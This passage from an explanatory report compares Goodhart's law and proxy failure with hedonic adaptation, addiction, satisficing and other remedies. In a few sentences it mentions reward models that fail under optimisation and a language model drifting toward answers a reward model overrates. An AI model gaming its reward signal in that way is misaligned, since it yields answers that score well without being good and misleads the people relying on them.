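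John and colleagues instead attribute tolerance to repeated use making the brain less sensitive to dopamine. Lower sensitivity would explain why users need more of the drug and why other activities appeal to them less. It could also explain withdrawal, because once the drug is gone, the brain's ordinary signals act on a less responsive system, and users feel worse than they did before they first took it. A raised reference point could also explain the loss of interest in other activities if the brain judges all pleasures against the same point, since a meal worth 10 would fall well short of a reference point of 25. Tolerance and withdrawal therefore don't show whether the cause is lower sensitivity, a raised reference point, or both.

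The drug's direct effect and the brain's adaptation may act on different experiences. *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction* reports that wanting depends on dopamine and liking on the brain's own opioids. A drug could therefore keep increasing wanting while adaptation reduces liking, leaving users craving something they hardly enjoy. Wanting can also persist against a person's better judgement. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes a model in which a strong punishment makes the value of drug-taking negative at the level of deliberate thought but leaves it positive in the circuits that control habitual movements.

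The ordinary hedonic treadmill returns people to where they began, but addiction can leave them worse off. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* simulates a virtual user whose mood falls steadily, with growing swings, as drug use continues, until consumption levels off. The simulations show that the proposed mechanisms could produce such a decline, not that they do so in every user.

Either process can occur with little of the other. Regular coffee drinkers may need a cup just to feel normal, without neglecting anything important. A gambler might bet the same amount every evening, without needing higher stakes, while their debts grow. In drug addiction, the two processes reinforce each other. Tolerance leads users to take larger doses, and each dose increases their tolerance and trains the brain to overvalue the drug.

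All this assumes that addicts are failing at a goal of their own. The economists Becker and Murphy argued in 1988 that people who take drugs reveal that they prefer to. If so, no proxy has failed. Ainslie replies that a drug has hijacked the brain when the preference for it is only temporary. Such a preference may arise because people discount the future steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.

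Suppose a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. A dose has a size of 50, and the benefit of abstaining has a size of 100 but arrives five days later. Ten days before the dose is available, the dose is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and abstaining is worth 100/16, or about 6.3, so the user plans to abstain. Once the dose is available, it is worth 50 and abstaining is worth only 100/6, or about 17, so he takes the dose.

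Ainslie would count whatever survives such reversals as a goal. By that standard, the pay rise is not a hijacking, because the employee wanted it beforehand and would still refuse to give it up after getting used to it.

### Objections to a single theory

John and colleagues propose that the same mechanism causes proxy failure in economics, biology and the brain. Several commentators doubt parts of this proposal, and their doubts are also relevant to whether the treadmill belongs in the same theory.

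Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, argues that the trouble often lies in the goal. No concrete measure could fully capture liberty, justice or holiness, so it makes little sense to say that a particular measure failed. Members of the Mafia sincerely observe Catholic rites without becoming holy, yet churches last for thousands of years. He thinks the "illusion" that they are achieving their goals sustains such institutions. Even in Hanoi, he blames the impossible project of building a new France in Asia more than counting rats.

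John and colleagues accept that proxies can sustain institutions by giving an illusion of success, but think Fernández-Dols goes too far in blaming the goals. They reply that an unattainable ideal may still be worth approaching and that a proxy can be improved. This reply is convincing where a better measure exists. For example, whether a legal answer is correct is a far better measure of its quality than how many citations it contains.

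Happiness is a harder case because it isn't clear whether life satisfaction or daily mood is the real goal, and a lottery win can affect the two differently. If one of them returns to its earlier level after the win, happiness has not necessarily done the same.

Another commentator, Pernu, thinks John and colleagues should drop the language of goals and agents and treat proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control. A controller acts to keep another system in a desired state, relying on a signal from that system, which adjusts in turn. On this view, whether something has failed depends on which system is considered. When a drug dominates somebody's life, the dopamine system is still working as it should, and only the larger system, the whole person, has failed.

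John and colleagues welcome the tools of control theory but reply that a controller's target state is itself a goal. They also deny that the larger system always sets the right standard. A company may profit by getting customers addicted, but the customers' own goals should arguably come first, even though the market is the larger system. Whether an artificial sweetener makes a proxy fail also depends on perspective. Sweetness is the body's proxy for nutritional value, and aspartame triggers it about 200 times as strongly as sugar. The proxy has failed as a way to find food, but the dieter wanted sweetness without the calories.

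Control theory can describe Goodhart's law and the hedonic treadmill as different faults in the same control loop. In a thermostat, the goal is a warm room and the proxy is the sensor's reading. Goodhart's law is like somebody holding a candle to the sensor, so that the heating switches off and the room gets cold. The treadmill is like a thermostat that raises its own target whenever the room warms up, so that the heating never switches off. Moving the sensor would repair the first fault and holding the target constant would repair the second, but neither repair would fix both.

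Burns, a third commentator, argues that proxies fail largely because the people using them and the people they measure want different things. The residents of Hanoi wanted a steady income more than they wanted fewer rats. But a person's memory has no aims that conflict with the decisions it informs, so if Burns is right, adaptation within one person falls outside the theory. Conflicting aims don't seem necessary for closed failure, though, since the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment failed under optimisation without anybody wanting them to.

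### Is it a mistake to get used to things?

So far, this report has treated fading happiness as a loss whenever lasting happiness was the goal. Gregory (2026), in *Take in Your Hen*, asks whether people misjudge their circumstances when their happiness fades. In the children's story behind the title, an old woman complains that her house is too small. A wise man tells her to take in her hen, then her goat, pig and cow. When she turns them all out, she is delighted with the same house. It seems that either her complaint or her later delight must be wrong.

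Gregory thinks both could be right. Emotions can be fitting or unfitting. Fear, for example, fits a spreading cancer better than a house spider. Whether a feeling is fitting doesn't depend on its usefulness, so laughing at the boss's bad joke can be wise but unfitting. For the same reason, Gregory sets aside the complaint that adaptation robs people of happiness, though he cites a 2006 estimate that 60 per cent of a gain in income does nothing for long-term happiness.

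A natural rule is that people should be happy to the extent that their circumstances are good. But circumstances could always be better, while happiness has a limit. If full happiness required the best possible circumstances, no amount of happiness would ever be fitting. The rule therefore has to assign full happiness to some attainable level of circumstances. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100 and rises in a straight line as circumstances improve, reaching 100 at that level. Suppose also that a certain person's life could realistically be worth between 5 and 10 units.

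| Circumstances that merit full happiness | Fitting happiness at 5 | Fitting happiness at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |

She should hardly be happy whatever happens if the level is set at 1,000, and as happy as possible whatever happens if it is set at 2. A level of 10 suits her, but would be useless to somebody whose life could range from 50 to 100. Gregory concludes that the level should depend on a person's circumstances and move with them, which is a form of hedonic adaptation. It should also move fairly quickly, because someone whose marriage kept her near full happiness for decades could hardly respond to further good news.

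The argument starts from nearly the same premise as Rayo and Becker's, that people have a limited scale of feeling, but it concerns what people ought to feel rather than what evolution would favour. It also distinguishes the treadmill from addiction, because getting used to a good job can be fitting, while a drug produces joy that nothing in the person's circumstances merits.

Gregory defends only some adaptation and leaves its exact speed open. He also leaves open whether the standard of comparison should be a person's past, what was likely to happen, or what could easily have happened. The choice matters for a prisoner held unjustly for years, whose past is grim but who could easily have been free. A standard based on his past would make contentment fitting, which seems wrong, while one based on what could easily have happened might not. Even fitting happiness would be a poor measure of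 how good somebody's life is, because the same level of happiness could be fitting in very different circumstances.

### Whether the same remedies work

If Goodhart's law and the treadmill were one process, a remedy for one should help with the other. Weaker incentives are a common remedy for gaming. As John and colleagues recount, the manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists for every keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Suppose a typist can put effort u into useful typing and g into useless tapping. Useful typing is worth u to the firm, the effort costs her u²/2 + g²/2, and she earns w for each unit of either. She does best by setting both u and g equal to w, so the value of her work minus the cost of her effort is

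w − w².

At w = 1 this is zero, because the cost of the tapping and typing cancels the value of the typing. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at w = 0.5. If she couldn't tap, w = 1 would be best and would yield 0.5. The possibility of gaming therefore halves the best incentive in this example, but some incentive is still better than none.

The evidence from real firms is indirect. Economists have tended to treat the survival of fixed wages as a sign that they work, but firms may also pay them because output is expensive to measure or because employees dislike uncertain pay. Weaker incentives would not slow adaptation. In the minimal model, a rise of 10 and a rise of 30 both lose half their effect each period.

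Satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best, protects against extreme errors in a proxy. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, an option with a score of 3 was probably good as well as lucky, while an option with a score of 12 was almost certainly just lucky. The protection depends on setting the threshold in the right place, a difficulty satisficing shares with early stopping.

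The forum post *Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart* applies Goodhart's Law to a person's own feelings. It recommends treating joy as a measure of whether something was good for you, and never as the target. It also warns against trusting theory over feelings. In its deliberately silly example, someone decides that the body only needs fuel and tries to live on olive oil and vitamins. Their cravings would be good evidence that the theory is wrong. The post offers no data and concedes that it has no answer for an AI system with unlimited power to optimise.

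Adaptation can undermine this advice, which is meant to keep people from gaming their feelings. If the reference point moves, joy measures improvement better than it measures how good things are. A person may learn something useful from her feelings about a new hobby, but if she consults them about a job she has had for ten years, she may mistake the ordinary fading of her joy for evidence that the job has got worse.

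Satisficing does not stop the fading either. Someone whose circumstances rise from 50 to 60 and stay there gets felt gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, about 20 in total. Someone who makes the same rise and then improves her circumstances by 5 every period gets 10 each time, or 200 over twenty periods, but she has to reach 155. Which is better depends on what she must give up to keep improving. Satisficing also works only if "good enough" stays fixed. A person who defines it as 10 above whatever she is used to will never stop seeking more.

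Variety seems a more promising remedy for both problems. A regulator can use several measures instead of one, or change them before agents learn to game them. Browning and Veit, in another commentary on the proxy-failure paper, write that animal welfare science long relied on signs of stress, such as hormone levels, and so neglected whether animals had good experiences. They expect a few well-chosen measures of different aspects of welfare to be more stable than any single one.

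John and colleagues point out that any consistent way of ranking options by several measures amounts to one combined score, which agents can still game. Adding measures helps because their weaknesses partly cancel out. In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) makes a bolder proposal that gives up consistency. He argues that bodies balance competing needs and keep adjusting their targets rather than maximising a single quantity. In his view, economic theory wrongly treats pleasure as the body's goal, and so treats the sale of highly addictive products as a legitimate response to what people want.

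John and colleagues like this proposal, but note that it includes little about how to curb such products. They cite simulations by Dulberg and colleagues (2023) in which artificial agents with several separate, possibly conflicting goals learned better than agents with a single goal, especially when their surroundings changed. The agents with several goals also explored more without being told to. These results are evidence that variety helps a learner, but not that it stops somebody else from gaming the measures.

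For a person, variety would mean rotating pleasures. Suppose a concert is worth 10 to someone who goes every week. With a = 0.5, her felt gain fades to nothing. If she goes every other week, the gain settles at about 6.7, but she feels a loss of 6.7 in the weeks between, so her average gain is zero. Rotation works better if another pleasure fills the gap so that she doesn't miss the concert, or if her sensitivity has dulled and recovers with rest. A fair test of variety would therefore have to ask people how they feel in the weeks between concerts as well as after them.

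Changing what people compare themselves with acts on the reference point directly. The wise man in the story did this by making the old woman's life worse for a while, and in the minimal model her suffering would cancel out her later delight. Remembering harder times might have some of the same effect with less suffering. But this remedy can make gaming worse. An employer who uses staff satisfaction as a measure of working conditions could raise the score by disparaging the alternatives, without improving those conditions.

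Other remedies for gaming have no obvious counterpart for adaptation. In an experiment by Fernández-Dols and colleagues, people could earn undeserved money by misreporting a coin toss. They did so when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when the instructions were clear and fair. Fairness can remove a wish to cheat, but no such wish makes the pleasure of a pay rise fade, or makes a language model drift towards answers that a reward model overrates.

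Joint limits on competition could help with both problems when people's standing depends on how they compare with others. John and colleagues borrow the economist Robert Frank's argument that if newborn marsupials could agree to halve the size of their forearms, the same ones would win the race to the teat, and all would save energy. Athletes can make such agreements, as they do when they ban doping.

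The same reasoning applies to the version of the minimal model in which the reference point is the average of a person's own past level and other people's present level. Suppose everyone has 80 and is used to it. If one person cuts back to 70 alone, perhaps to work fewer hours, she feels a loss of 10, which settles at 5 and stays there while the others remain at 80. If everyone cuts back together, each person feels a loss of only 5, which fades to nothing. An agreement to work less could spare people both a wasteful contest and most of the loss they would feel on leaving it. It would need enforcement, though, because anyone who broke it would get ahead of everyone else.
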